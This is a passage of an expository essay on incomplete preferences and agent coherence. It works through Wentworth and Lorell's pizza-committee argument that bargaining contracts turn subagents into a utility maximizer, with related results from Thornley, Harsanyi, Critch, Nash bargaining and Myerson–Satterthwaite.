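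If both members give up their vetoes, 14 of the 125 sequences end differently. In six, the committee ends with anchovy instead of mushroom, as when the offers are mushroom, anchovy and cheese, and John is a point worse off. In the other eight, it ends with pepperoni instead of anchovy, and David is a point worse off. The result never changes from mushroom to pepperoni. So whenever the contract changes the result, one member would have done better without it, and would want to withdraw if it did not bind. When the offers are instead to swap one particular pizza for another, two vetoes in a single run can leave both members worse off than they needed to be, as in the mushroom-to-anchovy-to-pepperoni chain.

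### When David keeps his veto

With probability 2/9, John gives up his veto and David keeps his. The committee will then move from mushroom to anchovy, but won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy. It prefers sausage to both, and both to mushroom and cheese. A utility function that assigns 0 to cheese, 1 to mushroom, 2 to anchovy, 2 to pepperoni and 3 to sausage therefore matches all the committee's choices, and Wentworth and Lorell count the committee as a utility maximizer.

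It is less clear whether the committee is now indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni. By the test in *There are no coherence theorems*, if it were indifferent, any small improvement to one option should break the tie. Suppose the menu gains an anchovy pizza with a better crust, which both members prefer to ordinary anchovy. David still prefers it to pepperoni, and John still prefers pepperoni. John blocks the move from pepperoni to the new pizza and David blocks the move back, so the committee still has a gap between the two and is strongly incomplete again. The apparent tie depends on there being only five toppings, and a longer menu would require another contract.

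Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent will swap in either direction, but this committee refuses both swaps. Wentworth and Lorell suggest ignoring this minor difference by assuming that every agent needs some small incentive before it trades.

The members can remove the tie without changing anyone's prospects. They toss a coin to decide whether anchovy ranks just below pepperoni or just above it. If it ranks below, anchovy has a final chance of 0.152 and pepperoni 0.296. If it ranks above, these figures swap, so each averages 0.224, as in the tie. The full contract then produces the middle ranking with probability 8/9 and David's own ranking with probability 1/9, and both members still expect a utility of 3.072. Wentworth and Lorell make the general claim, without working it out, that a system with gaps in its preferences that is not strongly incomplete can complete them at random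 and be indifferent to the change.

### Why the argument covers more than pizza

The general argument is about a system with finitely many possible states that moves from its current state to another exactly when it prefers the other. The argument depends on strong incompleteness, in which the system prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. Lack of preference is then not transitive, because the system has no preference between X and Z or between Z and Y, but it does have one between X and Y.

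Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, state the matching condition under its usual name, negative transitivity. If an agent prefers Y to X, then for any third option Z it must prefer Y to Z, or Z to X, or both. Choices based on a single utility function always satisfy this. Given transitive preferences, the condition holds exactly when there is no strong incompleteness. If Z is unranked against both X and Y, the condition fails. Suppose instead that Z is ranked against at least one of them. If Y beats Z or Z beats X, the condition is met directly. The remaining cases follow by transitivity, since if Z beats Y it also beats X, and if X beats Z then so does Y.

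Strong incompleteness does not require several members, though. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a decision-maker with one utility function who can't tell two options apart when their utilities are too close. Suppose a single diner assigns 0 to cheese, 2 to mushroom, 2.6 to anchovy, 3.2 to pepperoni and 5 to sausage, and notices only differences greater than 1. This diner has the same eight preferences as David and John and the same two missing ones. The diner's tastes already place anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni, and sharper perception would reveal this without any bargaining, whereas David and John adopt that ranking by agreement.

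#### Any strongly incomplete system can improve its odds

Let p be the probability that the system adds a preference for Z over X, and q the probability that it adds a preference for Y over Z. For David and John, X is mushroom, Y is pepperoni and Z is anchovy, so p is John's probability of giving up his veto and q is David's. The probability of ending with Z rises with p and falls with q. Both changes are continuous because the members draw only once and the probability of each final outcome is a weighted average of four cases.

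Now set both probabilities to 1 and compare the chance of Z with its original value.

- If Z is now more likely than before, keep q at 1 and reduce p. At p = 0 the chance of Z is below its original value, so by the intermediate value theorem some p in between restores it.
- If Z is now less likely than before, keep p at 1 and reduce q. At q = 0 the chance of Z is above its original value, so some q in between restores it.

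Either way, the chance of Z stays the same while some probability moves from X to Y, which every member welcomes. David and John are in the second case, since the chance of anchovy falls from 0.168 to 0.152 when both give up their vetoes. With three uniform offers, the chance of anchovy is (21 + 7p − 8q − pq)/125. Setting this equal to the original 21/125 gives q = 7p/(8 + p), so there are many balanced contracts. The probability that moves from mushroom to pepperoni is 6p/125, which is largest when p = 1 and q = 7/9.

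Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a gap in this step. Holding Y instead of X may change the system's later moves, and so may shift the chances of reaching other states. This causes no problem in the pizza example, because the committee gives up any other topping for sausage and so reaches sausage equally often under every contract. In general, they expect the later shifts to be good on balance if each state's value includes what it is likely to lead to as well as its immediate worth.

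#### Without strong incompleteness, there is a utility function

To build the function, put every state in a group of its own, then keep merging groups that have no preferences between their members until any two remaining groups have at least one preference between them. Suppose the system prefers Y, in one group, to X, in another, and let X′ be a second state in X's group, so the system has no preference between X and X′. It must have a preference between X′ and Y, since otherwise it would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer X′ to Y, since it would then prefer X′ to X. So it prefers Y to X′. Repeating the argument for every state in both groups shows that the system prefers all of one group to all of the other.

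The groups therefore form a single ranking, and a state's utility is its group's place in that ranking. In the original pizza committee, strong incompleteness prevents such a ranking. Anchovy can be grouped with either mushroom or pepperoni. If it is grouped with mushroom, the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy.

The result is a ranking of states. The size of the differences between groups has no meaning in this construction, so it remains open whether the merged committee also handles risk like an expected-utility maximizer.

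#### Only a completed committee has no such deal left

The members of a strongly incomplete committee can all gain from some contract, so they have a reason to change. A committee can be stable only if it has no strong incompleteness, and such a committee has a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group must act as a utility maximizer if it avoids dominated strategies, meaning those that are worse for every member than some alternative.

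A larger committee may be strongly incomplete in many places at once, and the argument doesn't determine which completion its members will choose. It shows only that if they settle on a contract they can't jointly improve, every possible result of the random draws must be free of strong incompleteness. Otherwise they could raise everyone's expected utility by adding a further deal that applied only in the bad case. The argument requires that arbitrary contracts be possible, that the bargaining succeed, and that the set of contracts be compact, a mathematical condition which ensures that there is a best contract and not just an endless series of better ones. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, one of the two writers accepts this step but wishes it were more constructive, since it shows that a good contract exists without showing how to find one.

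Another reader objected that a contract may not capture all the available gains. In this reader's example, the only offers are to trade X for Z and Z for Y. They arrive at random times, and the second kind is three times as common on average. To balance the two rates, the system accepts the first kind always and the second kind with probability 1/3. If one offer of the first kind arrives, followed by one of the second, the system completes the move from X to Y only a third of the time. The reply was that the argument was never meant to produce the best contract, since any improvement shows that a strongly incomplete system was not already doing as well as it could.

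Wentworth and Lorell add that if the traders in a market could all gain from such a contract, a third party could profit by designing it and keeping a share of the gains. Economists commonly hold that real markets have no single utility function, so Wentworth and Lorell ask why those economists haven't become rich by designing such contracts.

### The forecast of offers picks the ranking

The balanced probabilities depend on which offers the members expect, so their final ranking depends on their surroundings as well as their tastes. Throughout the table, David's and John's utilities stay fixed and they start with cheese. Only the forecast of offers changes. In the pepperoni-heavy forecast, each offer is cheese with probability 0.1, mushroom 0.1, anchovy 0.2, pepperoni 0.4 and sausage 0.2. The mushroom-heavy forecast swaps the probabilities of mushroom and pepperoni.

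| Forecast | John gives up his veto | David gives up his veto | Most likely place for anchovy | Gain for each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two uniform offers | Always | Always | Between mushroom and pepperoni | 0.040 |
| Three uniform offers | Always | 7/9 | Between mushroom and pepperoni | 0.048 |
| Four uniform offers | Always | 7/11 | Between mushroom and pepperoni | 0.040 |
| Three offers, pepperoni-heavy | Always | 11/56 | Tied with pepperoni | 0.014 |
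| Three offers, mushroom-heavy | 4/13 | Always | Tied with mushroom | 0.032 |

With two uniform offers, the vetoes balance exactly and no randomization is needed. As the number of offers grows, the committee has more time to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so the probability that David keeps his veto falls towards a limit of 1/3. When pepperoni is common, David keeps his veto about 80% of the time. When mushroom is common, John usually keeps his, because the committee would otherwise trade mushroom for anchovy too often.

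The pepperoni-heavy forecast also shows why Wentworth and Lorell introduced randomization. If both members simply gave up their vetoes, David's expected utility would fall from 3.099 to 3.023 and John's would rise from 3.172 to 3.366, so David would refuse to sign.

A contract based on a wrong forecast can leave a member worse off than no contract. If David and John expect uniform offers and settle on 7/9, but the offers turn out to skew toward pepperoni, David's expected utility is 3.048, about 0.05 less than without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members share beliefs about future offers, because members who disagree may find no pair of probabilities attractive to both.

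### What Wentworth and Lorell concede

To sign the contract, David and John must reason about the whole sequence of offers and give up utility in some cases to gain it in others, but while trading they compare only the two pizzas in front of them. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia". They find it plausible when a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance, but odd when the members sign the contract themselves. The results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* concern agents that plan ahead while they trade, which this setting excludes.

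If the members are consistently far-sighted, the utilities in the pizza table no longer determine their preferences. Suppose each offer names the pizza the committee must give up, and a nearby group of vegetarians will probably offer sausage in exchange for mushroom. If that offer has a 90% chance of coming and no others are possible, mushroom is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 to David and 3.8 to John. Both now prefer it to anchovy and to pepperoni, so the committee now has a preference between mushroom and anchovy without any contract. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest replacing each member's utilities with a value function, which includes the value of what a state may lead to as well as the state's own value. They expect the argument to mostly carry over.

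Mushroom loses value as the evening goes on and the vegetarians become less likely to appear. When the chance that they will appear is down to 40%, mushroom is worth 2.2 to David and 2.8 to John. David would again rather have anchovy, so the gap returns. Learning that there are fewer vegetarians than the members thought can have the same effect. A contract that fixes one ranking for good would soon be out of date. Wentworth and Lorell say that the members may have to commit to a policy, a rule for what to accept given the time and what they have learned. They leave a proof for this case to others.

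They raise two smaller problems in the comments. If John were exactly indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, the argument might need special handling. It also fails as written if the members assign zero probability to some offers. Suppose the committee starts with anchovy and knows that nobody will ever offer anchovy again. John's promise to accept it then can't replace any of the anchovy that David would give up, so the only balanced contract leaves David's veto in place, and nobody gains. Wentworth answers that the committee would then be indifferent between keeping its gap and filling it, so the argument still holds in a weaker form. Irreversible changes, such as a death, raise the same difficulty.

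### Two equally likely pumps

Thornley, commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, argues that even a far-sighted designer who sets a short-sighted agent's preferences may have no reason to complete them. In his example, the agent has a preferential gap between A and B, and the designer expects it to face one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, the A⁺ pump (the single-sweetening pump), choosing B over A leads to an offer of A⁺. In the second, the B⁺ pump, choosing A over B leads to an offer of B⁺. If the agent chooses A in the A⁺ pump or B in the B⁺ pump, it ends with a dominated result, one worse than another it could have had.

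Let r be the probability that the agent chooses A. Its chance of a dominated result is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r), which is 0.5 whatever r is. Completing the agent's preferences only changes r, so it doesn't reduce this chance. Thornley concludes that the designer must also believe that some pumps are more likely than others. If the A⁺ pump has probability 0.6, a designer can make the agent always choose B and reduce the chance of a dominated result to 0.4, but no lower.

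The calculation uses the same r for both pumps. Thornley says it makes no difference whether the agent follows the veto rule or chooses at random. That is true only if the agent starts with the same thing in both pumps.

Suppose first that the committee always starts with A. Under the veto rule it keeps A in both pumps, which is a dominated result only in the A⁺ pump, so its chance of a dominated result is 0.5. Thornley says that a fixed preference for A or for B also gives 0.5. The intermediate value argument fails here because the committee never ends up with B under that rule, so a promise to give up B for A⁺ can't offset the cases in which the committee accepts B and is stuck with it. If the improvements are small compared with the members' disagreement, no contract appeals to the member who favours A.

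Now suppose the agent starts with A in the A⁺ pump and with B in the B⁺ pump, so that the second pump mirrors the first. The veto rule makes it keep what it has in both pumps, so the chance of a dominated result is 1, not 0.5. Completing its preferences now helps. If it ranks B above A but below A⁺, it moves from A to B to A⁺ in the first pump and keeps B in the second. Compared with the veto rule, it ends with A⁺ instead of A half the time and with B as often as before. Both members gain, even if the designer thinks the two pumps equally likely. The chance of a dominated result falls to 0.5. It would fall to 0 for an agent that was indifferent between A and B, was willing to swap them, and preferred A⁺ and B⁺ to both, because that agent would end with A⁺ in the first pump and B⁺ in the second.

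| Agent | Starts with A in both pumps | Starts with A in one and B in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed preference between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Indifferent and willing to swap | 0.5 | 0 |

Thornley's counterexample therefore applies to agents that choose at random and to committees that always start at the same point. Wentworth and Lorell had in mind veto committees whose starting point varies with the pump, and their conclusion still holds for those.

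Thornley also warns that the chance of a dominated result is a poor guide to what a designer should want, even for an agent with no gaps. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for A⁻, and it values A⁺ at 11, A at 10 and A⁻ at 0. If it accepts A⁻, it has a 60% chance of then being offered A⁺, and otherwise it gets no further offer. Accepting A⁻ carries a 40% chance of a dominated result, against 60% for keeping A, but its expected value is only 6.6, while keeping A guarantees 10.

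Commitments can also help a short-sighted agent whose preferences are already complete. If David ate alone and held a pepperoni pizza, he would refuse to swap it for mushroom, which he likes less, even if the next person to arrive would have given him sausage for the mushroom. He would do better if he committed in advance to accept the first swap. Thornley takes this as a sign that the argument has more to do with the value of commitment for short-sighted agents than with incomplete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences that could see the second offer coming could instead accept the first swap because of where it leads, following what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule.

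## Is the merged committee a single expected-utility maximizer?

The contract in the previous section gives David and John one ranking of five toppings, but that ranking doesn't cover lotteries over them. Suppose the committee holds anchovy and someone offers to replace it with a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom. Anchovy is worth 3 to David and 1 to John, while the toss is worth 1.5 to David and 2.5 to John on average. David would refuse the toss, and if the committee already held the toss, John would refuse to trade it for anchovy. So the committee has a gap again, this time between a topping and a lottery. An expected-utility maximizer has no gaps of either kind, so to become one, the committee needs a contract that covers lotteries too.

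### Why efficient bargains look like weighted sums

Suppose a contract covers two equally likely situations. In the first, the committee chooses between pepperoni and anchovy, and the contract picks anchovy. In the second, it chooses between anchovy and the coin toss, and the contract picks the toss. If the members reversed both choices, David would lose 1 point in the first situation and gain 1.5 in the second, while John would gain 2 and lose 1.5. Each would be 0.25 points better off on average, so the original contract is wasteful. It gives up two of John's points for each one David gains in the first situation, but trades David's points for John's one for one in the second. An efficient contract trades the members' points at the same rate in every situation, which amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities.

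Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves this in general. Each policy can be drawn as a point, with David's expected utility on one axis and John's on the other. If the members can choose between policies at random before they start, they can reach every point on the line segment between any two policies, so the reachable points form a region without dents. The Pareto frontier is the part of the region's edge where neither member can gain unless the other loses. For any point on the frontier, there is a line through it that has the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives the two weights, and the policy at that point maximizes the weighted sum. Conversely, if a policy maximizes such a sum, no other policy is better for both members. Without randomization, the region can have dents, and an efficient policy inside a dent may not maximize any weighted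 sum.

The economist John Harsanyi had reached the same formula from a different starting point. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group that chooses between lotteries, and assumed that:

- every individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms;
- the group's preferences satisfy them too;
- whenever all individuals are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

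The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. By the third assumption, the value the group puts on a lottery can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. For each individual, the expected utility of a 50/50 mixture of two lotteries is the average of the lotteries' expected utilities. The same is true for the group, since it also maximizes expected utility. A function that preserves averages in this way is linear, up to a constant. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference, every weight is positive. The result requires everyone to agree on the probabilities.

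Harsanyi assumes that the group has complete preferences, so his theorem can't show that a committee with incomplete preferences will complete them. Critch doesn't assume this, but he shows only that an efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. He doesn't show that the group would use the same weights for a different set of options.

### The pizza committee's weights

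If David's utility has weight w and John's has weight 1 − w, cheese scores 0, mushroom 2 − w, pepperoni 3 − w, anchovy 1 + 2w and sausage 4. Anchovy ties with mushroom at w = 1/3 and with pepperoni at w = 2/3. In the earlier setting of three uniform offers, the committee can never lose a later offer by accepting a pizza now. The best policy for any given weights is therefore to accept a pizza whenever it scores higher than the current one, which gives these expected utilities:

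| David's weight | Place of anchovy | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Below mushroom (John's ranking) | 2.864 | 3.200 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Between mushroom and pepperoni | 3.056 | 3.104 |
| Above 2/3 | Above pepperoni (David's ranking) | 3.200 | 2.816 |

These three points are the corners of the frontier, and two straight edges connect them. The contract in which David gives up his veto with probability 7/9 is worth 3.072 to each member, which puts it on the edge between the points in the second and third rows. On that edge, David's weight is 2/3 and anchovy ties with pepperoni, and David's random draw breaks the tie. The contract is therefore efficient, so no rule for accepting offers, even a far-sighted one, would be better for both members. Under the mushroom-heavy forecast, John's draw breaks the other tie, at w = 1/3. With two uniform offers, the contract is at a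 corner, which is optimal for any weight between 1/3 and 2/3.

With a weight of 2/3, the committee also refuses the coin toss and keeps its anchovy. The toss scores 2.5 − w, which equals anchovy's score at w = 1/2 and is lower at w = 2/3. With a weight of 0.4, the committee would rank the toppings the same way but take the toss. Committees with the same ranking can therefore have different attitudes to risk, depending on their weights.

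### Who sets the weights

Efficiency rules out very little. As Critch points out, a policy that serves one player and ignores the other is efficient too, though no two nations would agree to it. The members can't just insist on equal weights either, because utility scales are arbitrary. If John doubled all his utilities, the thresholds would move from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 and 4/5. With equal weights, anchovy would then tie with mushroom instead of beating it.

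Harsanyi did argue for equal weights, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. He reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being put in the place of anyone in society would want to maximize average utility. But David and John know which of them they are, and an average makes sense only if their points are comparable. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), the economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorems have little relevance to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* presents a standard objection of this sort, that the utility numbers may have no connection to well-being. A committee that only wants an efficient deal can ignore the ethical dispute, but it still needs a way to choose its weights.

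Bargaining theory supplies them by starting from what each member gets if they fail to agree, here the veto rule's 3.024. Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties maximize the product of their gains over that point. His is the only solution that is efficient, treats members in symmetric positions alike, ignores the choice of utility scale, and stays the same when options that nobody chose disappear. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with a requirement that a member never lose when the set of possible deals expands in that member's favour. Their solution makes each member's gain proportional to the most that member could gain. In the pizza example, David could gain at most 0.072 before John would be better off without a deal, and John could gain at most 0.096.

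| Bargain | David's gain | John's gain | Chance that anchovy outranks pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.036 | 0.072 | 1/36 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.043 | 0.058 | 7/90 |
| The contract with the 7/9 draw | 0.048 | 0.048 | 1/9 |

The last column replaces ties with random draws between two strict rankings, as in the previous section. All three bargains lie on the same edge, so they have the same weights. Under these weights, anchovy and pepperoni tie for the committee, and the fairness rule determines how often each one wins.

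Soares accepts that utilities alone don't determine the outcome of a bargain and says that one also needs to know what each agent considers fair. He hopes that there are canonical answers. When two people split a prize, for instance, each could get the utility halfway between their best and worst deals, a rule that doesn't depend on how anyone's utility is scaled. In the pizza committee, this rule gives David a gain of 0.036 and John 0.048, but both could gain more. If the members keep increasing both gains in the same proportion until they reach the frontier, they get the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

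#### Markets set them by wealth

Economists have a version of this argument. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive market with well-behaved traders reaches the allocation that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Each trader's weight is the inverse of the utility they would get from an extra dollar, so richer traders generally count for more. If traders can also insure against every contingency, the market is complete, and its prices are the same as if one "representative agent" owned everything. *Why Not Subagents?* has an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", and describes its own result as the existence of a representative agent.

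Such an agent can represent Alice and Bob from the earlier market, who hold 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them. With their logarithmic utilities, Alice's weight a is her share of the wealth. The representative agent's utility is (1 + a) log P + (2 − a) log M, where P and M are the total numbers of peppers and mushrooms. It gives up 10 mushrooms for 10 peppers when Alice's share exceeds about 0.575. Bob loses from that trade if the weights stay fixed, so he would agree to merge only if other possible offers made up for the loss.

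If the traders have the same beliefs, complete insurance keeps these weights constant because they agree in advance to share good and bad luck. Without complete insurance, luck moves wealth between Alice and Bob and brings back the path dependence described earlier. Even in a complete market, a different starting distribution of wealth would produce a different representative agent.

### Fair bargains and the independence axiom

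Scott Garrabrant argues that a fair group should not always maximize expected utility. His approach, which *unpacking geometric rationality* rebuilds from small pieces, centers on products of utilities, as in Nash's bargaining solution. In his main example, a married couple must choose a city to live in. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston more strongly, so they would choose Boston. But Bob may get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. The couple think this is 80% likely and agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the plan already favors Bob.

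Garrabrant gives no figures, but these utilities, measured from no agreement, reproduce the pattern:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 9 |

With only the two cities available, Boston's product is 3 and Atlanta's is 2. With an 80% chance of California, Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice 1.2 and Bob 7.4, a product of 8.88. Boston as the fallback gives them 1 and 7.8, a product of 7.8. This reversal violates the independence axiom, because adding the same 80% chance of California to both options should not change which city is better.

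The usual objection is that someone can exploit the couple. Once the job falls through, a stranger offers to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they accept, they end up with the plan they rejected, minus a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they chose the plan as a whole, including Bob's good prospects in California. This protects them only if they keep to the plan after those prospects are gone.

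Someone who favours weighted sums can reply, as Soares did about markets, that the outcomes are described too coarsely. "Atlanta after Bob lost a chance at California" could have a different utility from "Atlanta when there was never a job". This restores the axiom, but the utility function must depend on what might have happened as well as what did.

The conflict with Critch's argument is smaller than it seems. If Alice's weight is 2/3, the two cities tie, so a weighted-sum maximizer could make both of the couple's choices. But it would be indifferent between those choices and the opposite ones, while the couple are not. A fair group may also strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes, which no expected-utility maximizer does. If the couple could randomize only between the two cities, they would maximize the Nash product by choosing Atlanta with probability 1/4. Similarly,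 under Nash's solution, David and John prefer a lottery with a 1/36 chance of David's ranking, and John's otherwise, to either ranking for certain.

### Members with different beliefs

So far the members have agreed on the probabilities. Suppose instead, as in the earlier example of the bookmaker, that David is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow and John is 90% sure it won't. They must choose tomorrow's pizza in advance, and the choice may depend on the weather. If the group satisfies the standard axioms and respects unanimous preferences between such plans, Harsanyi's argument still applies, and the group ranks plans by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Each member uses his own forecast. With equal weights, a topping in the rain contributes 0.9 times David's utility plus 0.1 times John's, and the multipliers swap when it is dry:

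| Topping | Contribution if it rains | Contribution if it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Pepperoni | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Anchovy | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sausage | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Cheese contributes 0 either way. A single agent with one forecast and one utility for each topping would produce a table with two proportional columns. Here the dry column is 1.4 times the rainy one for pepperoni and 0.4 times for anchovy. Changing the members' weights makes the columns proportional only if one member's weight is zero.

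Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved the general result in 1989. They considered two Bayesians, agents who each maximize expected utility using one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the agents differ in both beliefs and values but share some preference, the only Bayesian compromise that respects their shared preferences is to adopt all of one agent's beliefs and values. If they differ only in beliefs, a weighted average of their probabilities works, and if they differ only in values, Harsanyi's weighted sum of their utilities does. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), the same three allowed the value of a prize to depend on circumstances such as the weather, and still found the conditions for a compromise "very restrictive".

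The members can do better if the committee doesn't have to act as a single Bayesian. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members with different beliefs might rescue the merger argument with bets or insurance, but they don't work out how. Critch's paper, written six years earlier, contains much of the answer. In it, two players jointly build a machine to act for them. An efficient machine evaluates each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs. It also multiplies each player's starting weight by the probability that player assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. If David and John start with equal weights and it rains, David's weight rises to 0.9, which is above 2/3, so the committee uses David's ranking. If it is dry, David's weight falls to 0.1 and the committee uses John's. When the players have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and Critch recovers Harsanyi's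 formula.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each assign utility 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, whereas an even split gives each 20. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that no robot with fixed weights on the two utilities can match this, even if it breaks ties by colour. With Alice's weight between 1/3 and 2/3, it always splits the cake, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person. The colour matters to Alice and Bob only because they have in effect bet on it.

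Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind for a grid world called FrozenLake. One principal believed that every move succeeds and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that moves fail 20% of the time and wanted it to reach goal 2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first principal by 1.25, so eight multiply them by about 6. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, which permanently reduced the first principal's weight to zero.

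Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing principal would expect at each step. In the first run, the second principal remained optimistic until the agent turned, and then their expectations collapsed. The experiment illustrates the theorem in one toy environment and shows how abruptly a principal can lose influence.

#### What the merged committee maximizes

Before any observations, a committee with such a contract can rank all policies by a fixed weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. At any later point, it can rank all its remaining options with the current weights. Its preferences are complete in both cases. But no single utility function over pizzas, combined with a single set of beliefs, would produce all these rankings, because observations change what the committee wants as well as what it believes.

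One can still describe the committee as a single maximizer by adding a hidden coin toss to the world. The toss determines at the outset whose beliefs are true and whose utility function is the right one to pursue. The starting weights are the committee's probabilities for the coin, and it updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Critch shows that the efficient policies are exactly the optimal policies for such a world. The coin is fictional, though, and it links facts to values in a way that neither member accepts. David, for example, doesn't consider rain evidence about whether anchovy is tasty. Critch suggests that a person whose mind worked like this might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

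The deal is efficient only because Alice and Bob judge it by different beliefs, at least one of which is wrong. Suppose an outsider thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red. By that forecast, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob, while a lottery that ignored the colour, and gave Alice the whole cake 70% of the time and split it otherwise, would be worth 27 and 6. For any other forecast short of certainty, some such lottery also beats the bet. Economists call agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs spurious, and some of them deny that a group should respect it.

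The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob learned that Alice had already looked at the cake, he would change his forecast and decline the bet.

### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, thinks these difficulties point to a flaw in the ideal of a single maximizer. He also uses the example of dividing a cake, but supposes that Alice's and Bob's utilities are proportional to how much they get. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities would then give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to how they divide it. In the last case, a tiny incentive could lead the agent to give one person's share to the other. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to choose between the first two, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

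Ngo therefore proposes that agents merge into a decision procedure that each does best by following honestly. The simplest example is letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. Ngo grants that a full policy agreed in advance can be efficient, but such a policy has to specify what to do in every situation, and real bargainers can't foresee them all. They can more easily agree on a procedure that also covers situations they didn't foresee. Ngo's tentative design for a "coalitional" agent uses internal prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and votes to settle values.

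Ngo describes the idea as rough and says it needs far more mathematics. The coalition view differs from the weighted-sum view partly in which agents it applies to. Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximizers converge in the limit of perfect planning, but expects the coalition to be the better model until well past superhuman ability. A critic replied that such coalitions would be unstable, because the members could pick a leader at random and let that leader maximize. Ngo answered that this is far from the Pareto frontier. In the pizza example, a fair toss between David's ranking and John's gives David 3.032 and John 3.008. The middle ranking gives both more, and John would do better than with the toss even under the veto rule.

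## What could stop the members from reaching a deal?

The bargains described so far assume that David and John reach a deal. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell leave only one way for a merger to fail, "some kind of bargaining breakdown", and say little about what might cause it. Economists know of several causes. David or John may not know how much the other minds a swap, or the deal may be more trouble to make than it is worth. They may expect different offers, not trust each other to keep the deal, or face a choice that comes only once.

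### Hidden preferences

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to himself but not to the other. The two values are independent, and each comes from an interval in which every value is possible (formally, the probability density is positive throughout). Both people are risk-neutral and can pay in money. If the two intervals overlap, and no outsider adds money, then no way of bargaining has all three of these properties:

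- each side does best by being honest if the other is honest;
- each side expects not to lose by taking part, whatever his value;
- the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

The result covers haggling, sealed bids and any other procedure. A coordinator could ask both sides for their values and then play the original game on their behalf, so if any game were an exception to the theorem, there would also be an exception in which both sides report their values honestly.

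Members can miss a worthwhile deal when each knows only how much he himself values it. Suppose the committee holds mushroom, the last offer of the evening is anchovy, and David can pay John not to veto the swap. The payment John would need and the most David would pay are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1. The best possible procedure makes the swap only when David's amount exceeds John's by at least 25 cents. They can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if David's is higher. John asks for more than he needs, and David offers less than he would pay. If John needs 40 cents and David would pay 60, John asks for about 52 cents and David offers about 48, so they miss a swap worth 20 cents. On average they miss 44% of the worthwhile swaps but only 16% of the total gain, because the swaps they miss are the small ones. To make every worthwhile swap happen,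 an outsider would have to contribute an average of about 17 cents per negotiation, which is as much as the average gain from the swaps.

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay cited this theorem as a reason to doubt that members will always merge. But it doesn't apply to the original pizza contract. The balanced contract requires only that both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so neither has to reveal how strongly he feels. The contract is also efficient for any utilities that fit their two rankings, because weighted sums of such utilities can only produce John's ranking, the middle ranking or David's, in that order as David's weight grows, and the contract mixes the last two.

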